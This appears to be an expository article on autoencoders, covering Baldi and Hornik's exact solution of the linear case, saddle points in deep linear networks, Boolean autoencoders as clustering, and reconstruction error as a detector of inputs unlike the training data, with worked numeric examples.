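# Autoencoders in Baldi's theory, and their use to detect inputs unlike the training data

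## Networks trained to copy their input, and inputs unlike the training data

An autoencoder is a neural network trained to output a copy of its input. Most autoencoders send the input through a much smaller middle layer, so the network can succeed only by finding a compressed description of the data. Researchers have used autoencoders since the 1980s to compress data and to find structure in it. They have also used copying errors to detect unfamiliar inputs. When a network that copies its training images well makes a poor copy of a new image, the new image may be unlike anything in the training data. Such a warning is useful because networks in cars, hospitals and factories receive inputs that their training did not cover, and usually produce an output anyway. Much of the mathematics of what autoencoders learn comes from the computer scientist Pierre Baldi, who did part of the work with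 Kurt Hornik.

### Learning with the input as the target

A neural network is a chain of layers, each a list of numbers. The first layer holds the data, such as the brightness of every pixel in an image. Each number in a later layer, called a unit, is a weighted sum of the numbers in the layer before, usually passed through a fixed nonlinear function. The last layer is the output, and the layers in between are the hidden layers. Training adjusts the weights.

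Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, described the procedure that made networks with hidden layers practical. It compares the network's output $o$ with the desired output, the target $t$, and measures the error on one example as

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j (t_j - o_j)^2 .$$

Gradient descent computes the slope of $E$ with respect to each weight $w$, then moves every weight a small step downhill, $w \leftarrow w - \eta\, \partial E/\partial w$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The slopes for hidden units were hard to compute because these units have no targets. Rumelhart and his colleagues computed them by passing error signals backwards from the output layer, a method now known as back-propagation.

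Suppose a unit with a single weight $w$ has to copy an input of 2, so its output is $2w$ and its target is 2. With $w = 0.5$, the output is 1 and the error is 0.5. The slope of the error is $-2$, so a step with $\eta = 0.1$ raises the weight to 0.7. The output becomes 1.4 and the error falls to 0.18. Repeating the step brings $w$ ever closer to 1.

In supervised learning the targets are labels, such as the steering angle a human driver chose for each picture of the road. Unsupervised learning uses no labels. An autoencoder is trained by the same procedure as a supervised network, but with each input as its own target, so it can learn from unlabelled data. The error $E$ then measures how badly the network copies its input, and is called the reconstruction error.

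Autoencoders are usually traced to this same work, which came out as a report in September 1985 and as a book chapter in 1986; *Geoffrey E. Hinton's Publications* gives the year as 1986. One of its test cases was a puzzle that Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski had posed in 1985. The input has eight units, exactly one of them switched on, and the output must switch on the same one. The network has only three hidden units between input and output. Three on-off units have eight settings, so the network can solve the puzzle by giving each input its own three-digit binary number. The trained network in Rumelhart and colleagues did find eight distinct codes, though four of them included the value one half, which plain binary would not need. Eight on-off units can form 256 patterns, but the training set contained only eight, so training left open what the network would output for the other 248.

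An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which turns the input into the values of the middle layer, known as the code, and a decoder, which turns the code into an output the same size as the input. A middle layer smaller than the input is called a bottleneck. In *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation*, Pomerleau used camera images of the road measuring 30 by 32 pixels, or 960 numbers each. An autoencoder for these images with five middle units and one layer of weights on each side would have 4,800 weights in the encoder and another 4,800 in the decoder.

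If the middle layer had 960 units, each could hold one pixel, and the network would copy every image perfectly, including pure noise. Its reconstruction error would always be zero, so it couldn't be used to detect unfamiliar images. With a bottleneck of five units, each output image depends on just five numbers, so all the images the decoder can produce lie on a sheet of at most five dimensions inside a 960-dimensional space. The network can't accurately copy an image that lies off the sheet. Training moves and bends the sheet until it passes close to the training images, and in Pomerleau's case this meant that the hidden units encoded the features common to most of the pictures, such as road edges and lane markers. The network must therefore copy most conceivable images badly, but a particular unfamiliar image could still lie on the sheet.

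### The training distribution and what lies outside it

Statistical theory treats the training inputs as random draws from a probability distribution, the training distribution, here written $P$. Developers set some of the draws aside as a test set and report the network's accuracy on those. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, note that developers often assume that inputs in operation also come from $P$, which is called the closed-world assumption. Their review gives many ways this assumption can fail. For example, a vision system trained on daytime pictures is used at night, a camera starts to blur, the rain is heavier than anyone planned for, or a car developed for Europe encounters a Chinese traffic sign.

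If the inputs in operation follow some other distribution $Q$, the expected error of a network $f$ splits into two terms:

$$R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + \Delta_{P\to Q}(f).$$

A test set drawn from $P$ estimates the first term. A larger test set makes that estimate more precise but gives no information about the second term. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses that low error on $P$ implies low error on $Q$ only under some assumption about how the two are related. One textbook assumption is covariate shift, in which the inputs change while the rule connecting inputs to correct answers stays fixed, as with the pictures taken at night. Others are label shift, in which the mix of answers changes, and concept shift, in which the rule itself changes. An autoencoder uses only the input, so its reconstruction error cannot reveal a change in the rule that leaves the inputs as they were.

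Results are often better in practice than in the worst case. Miller and colleagues (2021) documented a strong linear relation between models' accuracy on the training distribution and their accuracy on other distributions. A model that does better than another on the training distribution therefore tends to do better elsewhere too, which helps in choosing between models. But *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) reports an exception, in which the shift was in how labels were distributed over the sources of the data. Across five training runs that differed only in random seed, performance on familiar data did not correlate strongly with performance on shifted data.

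A network's output is a poor guide to whether its input is unlike the training data. Many networks are classifiers, which choose among a fixed list of labels, and their last step rescales the outputs into probabilities, positive numbers that add up to 1. The list usually has no entry for "none of these", so one of the listed labels gets the highest probability, often by a wide margin because the rescaling uses exponentials. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and found that its highest probability averaged 91 percent.

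Current systems behave in a similar way. *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation* (2026) tested models that answer yes-or-no questions about medical images by removing the image, replacing it with a black rectangle, or swapping in an unrelated medical image. Confidence was the larger of the two answer probabilities, so a completely uncertain model would score 0.5. Average confidence was around 0.79 with no image or a black one, and 0.901 with an unrelated image. Letting a classifier decline to answer when its confidence is low also helps less as inputs move further from the training data. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) tested this with artificially corrupted photographs and with cancer images from a hospital system outside the training data. It found that as the shift grew, declining no longer left the classifier with the inputs it could handle. These findings support using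 a separate monitor to judge whether an input is familiar, while the task network performs the task.

### Anomaly, novelty, out-of-distribution

Researchers use several terms for nearly the same kind of check. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) tries to distinguish them. In its scheme, anomaly detection starts from a definition of what is normal and looks for departures from it, such as a scratch on a manufactured part. Novelty detection looks for inputs that fit no training category, often so that a system can learn from them later. Outlier detection is given the whole dataset at the start and picks out the members that differ from the rest. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, a term that dates from 2017, usually concerns a classifier that must reject inputs from unknown classes while still classifying the known ones correctly.

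Other papers define these categories differently. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) takes horses as the normal case, which makes a zebra an anomaly and a new breed of horse a novelty. Yang and colleagues would probably count the new breed as neither, since they want the normal class to apply regardless of sub-class. The meaning of OOD has also changed more recently. Models such as CLIP are trained on enormous collections of captioned images that include almost everything. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers using CLIP therefore count an image as OOD when it matches none of the class names that the user supplies, whatever the training data contained.

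For autoencoders, the older definition of an OOD, or unfamiliar, input is the useful one: an input that does not come from the training distribution. Someone still has to decide which differences from the training data matter. Yang and colleagues observe that in most applications people want a classifier to cope with changes of style or lighting and refuse only new kinds of object, whereas in medical imaging it can be right to refuse anything that deviates from the training data.

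### How to judge a detector

Almost every detector computes a novelty score for each input, meant to be higher for unfamiliar inputs, and reports the input as unfamiliar if the score exceeds a threshold. For an autoencoder, the obvious score is the reconstruction error. The detector makes an error if it reports a familiar input (a false alarm) or fails to report an unfamiliar one (a missed detection).

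In an example with ten inputs, six are familiar and score 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 and 9. The other four are unfamiliar and score 4, 8, 11 and 14.

| Threshold | False alarms (of 6) | Missed detections (of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 2 |

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed detections, and no threshold in this example avoids both. To compare detectors without first choosing a threshold, researchers use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) defines it as the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one, with half credit for ties. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect detection gives 1. The example has $4 \times 6 = 24$ pairs of an unfamiliar and a familiar input. The unfamiliar input with score 4 scores higher than two familiar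 ones and ties with a third, which adds 2.5. The one with score 8 scores higher than five, and those with 11 and 14 each score higher than all six. The sum is 19.5, so the AUROC is $19.5/24 \approx 0.81$.

A deployed detector needs a threshold, but the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't help in choosing one. Researchers therefore often add an error rate at one particular threshold, but its definition varies between papers. In *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error, it is the share of familiar inputs that raise an alarm when the threshold is low enough to catch 95 percent of the unfamiliar ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* uses almost the same name, FPR95, for the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector misses when 95 percent of the familiar ones pass. The share of a running system's alarms that are false also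 depends on how rare unfamiliar inputs are.

An AUROC also depends on both datasets being compared, and it can change a good deal when the unfamiliar one does. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured familiarity by the highest probability their digit classifier gave to any digit. That probability was high for nearly everything but a little lower for unfamiliar images, which was enough for an AUROC of 0.99 against one kind of random noise. Against printed letters, the AUROC was 0.85. For a network that tagged parts of speech in newspaper text, it was 0.80 against tweets but only 0.61 against weblogs, which are closer to newspapers in style. A high AUROC against noise is therefore weak evidence that a detector will catch the unfamiliar inputs most similar to familiar ones.

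There is a theoretical reason for this. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, recall that the best possible score is the ratio $p_{\text{ood}}(x)/p_{\text{id}}(x)$, the probability density of the input among unfamiliar inputs divided by its density among familiar ones. No other score catches more unfamiliar inputs at the same rate of false alarms. But the numerator describes inputs that nobody has collected yet, so a detector built from training data alone has to rely on an assumption about them. The ratio also doesn't take the task into account. When they tested fourteen methods on datasets where several people had labelled each item, they found that the methods best at spotting unfamiliar inputs were often not the best at finding where the task network made avoidable errors. The network can give the right answer for an unfamiliar input and the wrong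 answer for a familiar one.

### Baldi's results and the converse that detection needs

The meaning of an autoencoder's reconstruction error depends on what the network has learned, which Baldi worked out exactly for two kinds of network. In *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis* (1989), Baldi and Hornik studied networks whose units compute only weighted sums. They showed that the best of these networks keep the directions along which the training data vary most and discard the others. In *Autoencoders, Unsupervised Learning, and Deep Architectures* (2012), Baldi set out a general framework and used it to solve the case of units that take only the values 0 and 1, where learning amounts to clustering the data.

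Training an autoencoder lowers its reconstruction error on the training inputs. A detector relies on the converse, that an input with a low error resembles the training inputs, but gradient descent does not enforce this. When does a low error show that an input resembles the training inputs?

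## The linear autoencoder, solved exactly

That question has an exact answer for networks made only of linear units, which output their weighted sums unchanged. Baldi and Hornik proved a theorem from which follows a short formula for the reconstruction error on any input, whether or not it resembles the training data. As they pointed out, nobody needs to train such a network, because standard linear algebra finds the best weights faster. It is still worth studying because anyone can work out by hand each step from the training data to the error on a new input.

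### Two matrices and a narrow middle layer

Let each input $x$ consist of $n$ numbers and let the middle layer have $p$ units, with $p < n$. The encoder's weights form a matrix $B$ with $p$ rows and $n$ columns, and the decoder's weights a matrix $A$ with $n$ rows and $p$ columns. The code is $Bx$ and the output is $ABx$, or $Wx$ for short, with $W = AB$. Training on inputs $x_1, \dots, x_T$ minimises the average squared error

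$$E(A,B) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert x_t - ABx_t \rVert^2 .$$

Suppose the training inputs average to zero. If they don't, one can subtract their mean first, or add a unit with a fixed value that lets the network learn the shift. Baldi and Lu (2011) point out in *Complex-Valued Autoencoders* that the centred and uncentred problems generally have different solutions. Without the shift, the possible outputs form a flat space through the origin, which may be far from the data.

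With the mean at zero, the network's error depends on the training data only through their covariance matrix $\Sigma = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t x_t x_t^{\top}$. Its diagonal holds the variance of each input number, and its other entries measure how pairs of numbers vary together. (Baldi and Hornik used sums instead of averages, which multiplies $E$ and $\Sigma$ by $T$ and changes nothing else.)

As an example, take two thermometers in the same room, each reading given as a deviation from that thermometer's average. The training set has four inputs: $(3,3)$, $(-3,-3)$, $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. Their mean is zero and their covariance matrix is

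$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With $p = 1$, the network must squeeze both readings through a single number.

An error function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph, and a convex function has no valleys apart from its lowest one. The squared error is convex in $W$, but the problem of finding the best weights is not convex. Baldi and Lu list the belief that it is convex among the common misconceptions about linear autoencoders. The bottleneck restricts $W$ to matrices of rank at most $p$, meaning that their outputs fill at most $p$ dimensions, and the average of two such matrices can have a higher rank. With one middle unit, $W$ could copy the first reading and set the second to zero, or do the reverse. The average of these two matrices halves both readings, which takes two middle units. The problem is not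 convex in the weights either. Reversing the sign of every weight in $A$ and $B$ leaves $AB$ unchanged, so the best network has a mirror image that is equally good. Halfway between the two, all weights are zero, and the average error in the example is 10, compared with 1 for either network.

If one matrix stays fixed, though, $E$ is convex in the other, and finding the best values is ordinary regression. Take the decoder $A$ as fixed, with $p$ independent columns, and assume that $\Sigma$ is invertible. The best encoder is

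$$B = (A^{\top}A)^{-1}A^{\top}.$$

This formula does not contain the data. A fixed decoder $A$ can produce only points in the space spanned by its columns, and the best output for any input is the nearest point in that space. This encoder finds that point, so $W$ becomes $P_A$, the orthogonal projection onto the column space of $A$.

With the encoder fixed instead, the best decoder is

$$A = \Sigma B^{\top}(B\Sigma B^{\top})^{-1},$$

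which does depend on the data, because the decoder has to estimate whatever the encoder discarded. Suppose the encoder passes on only the first thermometer, so $B = (1, 0)$. The best decoder then has the weights 1 and 0.8. It copies the first reading and estimates the second as 0.8 times the first, for an average error of 1.8. Refitting the encoder to this decoder lowers the error to 1.10, refitting the decoder lowers it to 1.01, and one more step gives 1.001. The weights for the two thermometers become nearly equal along the way. Baldi and Lu proved that such alternation always converges to a point where neither matrix can improve alone, and ran it on 1,000 images of handwritten sevens, with 784 inputs and ten middle units.

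The alternation makes no progress, however, if it starts from $B = (1, -1)$. The best decoder for this encoder has weights $\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$, and the best encoder for that decoder is $(1,-1)$ again, so the error stays at 9.

### The theorem and its proof

An eigenvector of $\Sigma$ is a direction $u$ that $\Sigma$ only scales, so that $\Sigma u = \lambda u$. The factor $\lambda$, its eigenvalue, is the variance of the data along $u$. In the example, the readings have variance 9 along $(1,1)$, where the thermometers rise and fall together, and variance 1 along $(1,-1)$, where one rises as the other falls. Principal component analysis (PCA), an older statistical method, keeps the $p$ eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Their span is called the principal subspace.

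At a critical point every slope of $E$ is zero, so gradient descent stops there. The point may be a minimum, or it may be a saddle, from which the error rises in some directions and falls in others. Baldi and Hornik assumed that $\Sigma$ is invertible and has $n$ distinct eigenvalues $\lambda_1 > \dots > \lambda_n > 0$. They proved that two matrices of full rank $p$ form a critical point exactly when

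$$A = U_{\mathcal I}\,C, \qquad B = C^{-1}U_{\mathcal I}^{\top}.$$

The columns of $U_{\mathcal I}$ are any $p$ of the eigenvectors, scaled to length 1, and $C$ is any invertible $p \times p$ matrix. The network then projects its input onto the chosen eigenvectors, and its average error is the sum of the eigenvalues left out:

$$W = U_{\mathcal I}U_{\mathcal I}^{\top}, \qquad E = \sum_{i \notin \mathcal I} \lambda_i .$$

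Choosing the eigenvectors with the $p$ largest eigenvalues gives the only minimum, local or global. All other choices give saddles, and so do the critical points where $A$ or $B$ has rank below $p$. In the example, the minimum keeps $(1,1)$ and has an average error of 1. The alternation got stuck at the only other full-rank critical point, which keeps $(1,-1)$ and has an average error of 9. Larger networks have far more saddles. A linear autoencoder for Pomerleau's 960-pixel road images with five middle units would have about 6.7 trillion ways to choose five eigenvectors, and all but one would give saddles.

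The proof begins with the two slopes. At a critical point the slope with respect to $B$ is zero, so $B$ is the best encoder for $A$ and $W = P_A$. The slope with respect to $A$ is also zero, which gives $AB\Sigma B^{\top} = \Sigma B^{\top}$. Multiplying on the right by $A^{\top}$ and replacing $AB$ by $P_A$, which is symmetric, turns this into

$$P_A \Sigma P_A = \Sigma P_A .$$

The left side is symmetric, so the right side must be too, and therefore $\Sigma P_A = P_A \Sigma$. When the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ are all different, a matrix commutes with $\Sigma$ only if it is diagonal in the eigenvector basis. Because $P_A$ is a projection, its diagonal entries in this basis are zeros and ones, with exactly $p$ ones. The network therefore copies the data perfectly along $p$ eigenvectors and deletes it along the others, and its average error is the variance it deletes.

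It remains to show that the wrong choices are saddles. Suppose the network keeps $u_j$ and drops $u_k$, although $\lambda_k > \lambda_j$. Baldi and Hornik tilted the kept direction slightly, from $u_j$ to $(u_j + \varepsilon u_k)/\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}$. This changes the error by

$$-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{1+\varepsilon^2}\,(\lambda_k - \lambda_j),$$

which is negative however small the tilt. Better networks therefore lie arbitrarily close by. The point can't be a maximum either, since $E$ is strictly convex in $B$ when $A$ is fixed. At the bad critical point of the example, a tilt of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ lowers the error from 9 to 8.92. When $A$ or $B$ has too low a rank, some of the middle layer's capacity is idle. Small changes to the idle weights then open a way down without raising the error first.

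Gradient descent therefore cannot settle in a poor local minimum, because this problem has none, but it can still lose a lot of time near a saddle. Baldi noted in *Linear Learning* that the saddles with the lowest errors are the hardest to leave, because fewer directions lead down from them. Since all the critical points are known, *Numerically Recovering the Critical Points of a Deep Linear Autoencoder* (2019) used them to test algorithms that search for critical points. All the algorithms found some, but they needed strict cutoffs to be accurate, and they found certain kinds more often than others.

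The absence of local minima also depends on the network being fully connected. Baldi and Lu warn that linear networks can have local minima if some weights are held fixed, as when each unit is connected to only part of the previous layer. Their theorem extends the result to complex numbers, which arise in Fourier transforms and quantum mechanics. The critical points have the same form, with the conjugate transpose in place of the transpose, and one proof covers both real and complex numbers. The theorem also covers networks whose targets differ from their inputs, such as a denoising autoencoder, which receives a noisy input and must output the clean version.

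### The error on a new input

After successful training, $W$ is the orthogonal projection $P$ onto the principal subspace. This holds for every input, whether or not it was in the training set, so

$$\lVert x - Wx \rVert^2 = \lVert x - Px \rVert^2 .$$

The right side is the squared distance from $x$ to the principal subspace. Baldi and Hornik presented this as a precise answer to how a trained network treats a pattern outside its training data. So in a linear autoencoder, a low reconstruction error means that the input lies close to the flat space along which the training data vary most.

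With the two thermometers, the projection replaces both readings by their average:

| Input | Output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| $(3,3)$, in the training set | $(3,3)$ | 0 |
| $(1,-1)$, in the training set | $(0,0)$ | 2 |
| $(2,0)$, new | $(1,1)$ | 2 |
| $(3,-3)$, new | $(0,0)$ | 18 |

The squared error of any input is $(x_1 - x_2)^2/2$, so the network measures how much the two thermometers disagree. The error of $(2,0)$ is not unusual, since two of the training inputs have the same error. The error of $(3,-3)$ is nine times the largest training error. But the error of $(300,300)$ is zero, because the error depends only on the difference between the readings.

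Baldi and Lu showed that part of this holds before training has finished. For any decoder, if the encoder is the best one for it, the error is the squared distance from the input to the space spanned by the decoder's columns. In the example, the error of a network stuck at the saddle would therefore be the squared distance to the wrong line. The network would copy $(3,-3)$ perfectly and give the training input $(3,3)$ an error of 18.

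The formula also requires an invertible $\Sigma$, but for image data $\Sigma$ is often not invertible. Suppose a third thermometer showed its average throughout training. Its centered reading was always zero, so the encoder's weight for it had no effect on the error, and gradient descent left that weight at its random starting value. If the reading later changes, the random weight disturbs the code. The same happens with a pixel that is black in every training image. The error can then be larger than the squared distance, but never smaller, because all outputs still lie in the space spanned by the decoder's columns. The remedy in Baldi and Lu is to restate the problem in the smaller space that the training inputs span.

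The $p$th eigenvalue must also be larger than the next one. *Optimal Linear Baseline Models for Scientific Machine Learning* (2025) proves that without this gap the best linear autoencoder is not unique, unless the bottleneck is wide enough to lose nothing. If both eigenvalues in the example were 5, every line through the mean would be equally good, and the error on $(2,0)$ could be anything from 0 to 4, depending on which line training found. If the gap is small but not zero, small changes in the training set can still rotate the subspace a long way and change which inputs look unfamiliar.

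Feeding a linear autoencoder's output back in as a new input changes nothing, since projecting a point that already lies in the subspace leaves it where it is ($P^2 = P$). The input $(2,0)$ becomes $(1,1)$ on the first pass and stays there. Baldi and Lu state this for every full-rank network whose encoder is the best one for its decoder. Stable outputs don't prove that training has succeeded. The earlier network that passed on only the first thermometer turns $(2,0)$ into $(2, 1.6)$, which stays there on later passes, although the network is not at a critical point.

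### What the middle units compute

In the theorem, $C$ can be any invertible matrix, because it cancels in the product: $(AC)(C^{-1}B) = AB$. Training determines the subspace but not the coordinates that the middle units use within it. In the example, a decoder with weights $(1,1)$ and an encoder with weights $(0.5, 0.5)$ produce the same outputs as a decoder with $(10,10)$ and an encoder with $(0.05, 0.05)$. If $C$ is the identity matrix, each middle unit computes one principal component, the coordinate of the input along one eigenvector. Baldi and Hornik expected $C$ to look random after gradient descent, with the work spread evenly over the middle units. They thought this was why earlier simulations had not revealed the connection with PCA.

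The reconstruction error is the same for every $C$, so the choice of $C$ doesn't affect a detector that uses only the error. It does affect a detector that uses the size of the code, since codes in the second network above are ten times smaller. Training often includes an $L_2$ penalty, a term added to the training error in proportion to the sum of the squared weights, which removes most of the freedom in $C$. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (2019) proves that this penalty makes the network learn the principal directions themselves, which a standard matrix decomposition can recover from the decoder. The penalty also shrinks the output. If it adds 0.9 times the sum of the squared weights to the average error in the thermometer example, the network returns $(3,3)$ as $(2.7, 2.7)$. The distance formula is then only approximate, even for inputs in the principal subspace.

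The choice $C = I$ also connects autoencoders with Hebbian learning, an older idea about learning in the brain, in which the connection between two units grows stronger when both are active together. Oja showed in 1982 that a single linear unit trained by a constrained form of this rule ends up with the top eigenvector as its weights. Baldi and Hornik observed that an autoencoder with one middle unit learns the same weights, apart from their scale. They left open whether the same holds for several units learning at once.

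Baldi then proposed an algorithm that makes the similarity visible. It takes a gradient step for the decoder alone and copies the result, transposed, into the encoder, so no error signal has to travel back to the encoder. For a single input $x$ with code $y = A^{\top}x$, the step is

$$A \leftarrow A + \eta\,(x - Ay)\,y^{\top}.$$

The term $\eta\,x y^{\top}$ is Hebb's product of two activities, and the term $-\eta\,A y y^{\top}$ stops the weights from growing without limit. His analysis requires $\eta$ to be below $1/(2\lambda_1)$, which is 1/18 for the thermometers. With larger steps the weights may oscillate. He found that the algorithm cannot drop a wrong eigenvector it learned early on.

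### Several linear layers

Adding more linear layers doesn't expand the set of functions the network can compute, because the product of several matrices is a single matrix whose rank is limited by the narrowest layer. Baldi and Lu compare three ways to compress ten inputs to three numbers. The first network has a single hidden layer of three units, and the second has hidden layers of five, three and five units. The third design is a stack, in which an autoencoder with five hidden units learns first, and a second autoencoder then learns to compress its codes from five numbers to three. All three designs have the same optimal solution, PCA with the top three eigenvalues.

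Training the stack one layer at a time can reach this optimum because the top three eigenvectors are among the top five, so the first stage discards nothing that the second must keep. But the first code has to preserve distances, which it does when the encoder is the transpose of the decoder. Suppose three uncorrelated inputs have variances 9, 4 and 1. A first autoencoder with two middle units keeps the inputs with variances 9 and 4. If its code holds their values unchanged, a second autoencoder with one middle unit keeps the first value, and the total error is $4 + 1 = 5$, the lowest possible. If the first code instead holds one tenth of the first value, which the decoder can undo exactly, the variances in the code are 0.09 and 4. The second autoencoder then keeps the second value, and the total error is $9 + 1 = 10$.

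Training all the layers together raises the question of local minima again. Baldi and Hornik stated without proof that the main features of their result hold for several hidden layers. Baldi later gave an informal argument. Multiplying the matrices before the narrowest layer into one matrix, and those after it into another, leaves a network with one hidden layer. That network has no local minima, so the deep one should have none either.

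Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, showed a gap in this reasoning. Two networks can compute the same functions and still have differently shaped error surfaces, because the shape depends on how the weights enter the function. His counterexample is $2w^2 + w^3$, which comes from multiplying three small matrices built from one weight $w$. This expression can equal any number, just as a free variable $a$ can, but it has a local minimum at $w = 0$, while $a$ has none.

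Kawaguchi proved that the statement was correct. For linear networks of any depth and any layer widths, every local minimum of the squared error is a global minimum, provided that the data matrices have full rank, the relevant eigenvalues are distinct, and the network has no more outputs than inputs. He also found a way in which depth makes training harder. With one hidden layer, every saddle has at least one direction that curves downwards, but with two or more hidden layers, some saddles have no such direction. For example, in a network with one hidden layer and a single weight per layer, the error is $(1 - ab)^2$, and raising both weights from 0 to 0.1 lowers it from 1 to 0.980. With a second hidden layer the error is $(1 - abc)^2$, and raising all three weights by the same amount lowers it only to 0.998.

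Kawaguchi's paper extends the result to networks of rectified linear units, which output zero when their weighted sum is negative, but only by assuming that the units switch on and off independently of the input. This assumption doesn't hold in real networks, where the input determines which units are on.

### Nonlinear units and curved data

Bourlard and Kamp (1988), in *Auto-association by multilayer perceptrons and singular value decomposition*, reached much of this independently. They computed the best weights directly with the singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the best lower-rank approximation of a matrix. Baldi and Hornik noted that their theorem includes these results for the linear case and adds a description of the saddle points.

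Bourlard and Kamp argued that nonlinear functions in the hidden units are "useless" in an autoencoder with one hidden layer and linear outputs. All outputs still lie in a flat space of $p$ dimensions, so the error on the training data can't be lower than that of PCA. The network can come as close to PCA as desired, because the usual nonlinear functions are almost straight near zero. For example, the sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-z})$ is close to $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 z$ for small $z$. Small encoder weights keep $z$ small, and large decoder weights restore the scale.

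*Autoencoders reloaded* (Bourlard and Kabil, 2022) recounts the original test, which used five hidden units and 60 speech vectors of 16 numbers each. Back-propagation could not improve the weights given by the decomposition. It always stopped at a higher error when it started from random weights, in what Bourlard and Kabil describe as various local minima. This result doesn't contradict Baldi and Hornik's theorem, which covers only linear units.

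Nonlinear autoencoders can behave differently from PCA on new inputs. *Nonlinear autoassociation is not equivalent to PCA* (2000) calls the belief that the two are equivalent a common misperception. For a linear autoencoder, the reconstruction error as a function of the input is flat or has a single valley. The paper reports that nonlinear hidden units can produce several separate valleys, which suits data that form several groups. This is compatible with Bourlard and Kamp's argument, which concerns the lowest possible error on the training data, while a detector depends on the error everywhere else. For example, a sigmoid never exceeds 1, so the outputs of a network with sigmoid hidden units are limited in size. Its error therefore becomes large for inputs far enough out along $(1,1)$, where the linear network's error stays at zero.

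A linear autoencoder also misses any structure that the covariance matrix does not capture. A bell-shaped cloud of points with the same covariance as the four thermometer readings would produce the same network, and so the same errors on all new inputs. Curved data are also a problem, because an autoencoder with a linear decoder can reproduce a set of points exactly only if the set is flat, as *Model reduction of parametric ordinary differential equations via autoencoders* (2025) shows. Suppose the training inputs are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1. The angle alone identifies each input, but a linear autoencoder with one middle unit can only project the inputs onto a line through the centre. Its average squared error is one half, and for some training inputs the error is 1. The error is zero at the centre of the circle, where there are no training inputs.

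## The Boolean autoencoder, clustering and stacked layers

The Boolean autoencoder, which Baldi also solved, is the opposite extreme from the linear one. Every number in it is 0 or 1, and its encoder and decoder can compute any function. Training it amounts to clustering the inputs, so a low reconstruction error means that an input is close to the centre of a cluster. Baldi derived both the linear and Boolean cases from one general definition, which he also used to study autoencoders stacked into deep networks.

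### One definition for both cases

In the framework of Baldi, an autoencoder has a set $F$ of values that each input and output number can take, and a set $G$ of values that each middle unit can take. Inputs consist of $n$ numbers and codes of $p$. A class $\mathcal B$ contains the encoders that the network can implement, which are functions from $F^n$ to $G^p$. A class $\mathcal A$ contains the possible decoders, which are functions from $G^p$ to $F^n$. The definition is complete with a training set $x_1, \dots, x_T$ and a distortion measure $\Delta$, which gives the difference between an input and an output. Training looks for the encoder $B$ and decoder $A$ with the smallest total distortion

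$$E(A,B) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta\big(x_t,\, A(B(x_t))\big).$$

In the linear autoencoder, $F$ and $G$ are both the real numbers, the two classes contain all matrices of the right size, and $\Delta$ is the squared distance. In the Boolean autoencoder, $F$ and $G$ are both $\{0,1\}$, the classes contain all functions, and $\Delta$ is the Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two strings of bits differ. $F$ and $G$ can also differ, as in an autoencoder with real inputs and binary codes. Training this autoencoder is the same problem as k-means clustering, a standard method that represents each group of points by its mean.

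| Autoencoder | Inputs $F$ | Codes $G$ | Functions allowed | Result of ideal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | real numbers | real numbers | matrices | the principal subspace |
| Boolean | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | all | $2^p$ clusters of bit strings |
| Mixed | real numbers | 0 or 1 | all | $2^p$ clusters of points |

With real-valued codes, allowing all functions would make the bottleneck useless, because the encoder could store a list of numbers in a single number by interleaving their digits. For example, 0.25 and 0.71 would become 0.2751. Binary codes prevent this because $p$ bits have only $2^p$ settings. A Boolean autoencoder with two middle units can produce at most four different outputs, however complicated its encoder and decoder are.

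### Training as clustering

As in the linear network, the best encoder for a fixed decoder is easy to find, and so is the best decoder for a fixed encoder. A fixed decoder turns the $2^p$ codes into $2^p$ bit strings, which serve as centroids. The encoder can choose a code for each input separately, so the best encoder gives each input the code of the nearest centroid.

If the encoder is fixed instead, all inputs with the same code form a cluster, and the decoder must map them all to the same string. The total Hamming distance is a sum over bit positions, so each bit of that string can be chosen separately. A bit is wrong for every input in the cluster that has the other value, so the best decoder outputs the majority value in each position, or either value in a tie. Training a Boolean autoencoder therefore means dividing the training inputs into at most $2^p$ clusters so that the total distance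 between the inputs and their clusters' majority strings is as small as possible.

Suppose the data are the six strings 0000, 0001, 0010, 1111, 1110 and 1101, and the autoencoder has one middle unit, which allows two codes and so two clusters. If the first three strings form one cluster and the last three the other, the majority strings are 0000 and 1111. The distances within each cluster are 0, 1 and 1, so the total distortion is 4. No solution can do better, because two centroids can match at most two of the six different strings exactly, and each of the other four is at a distance of at least 1.

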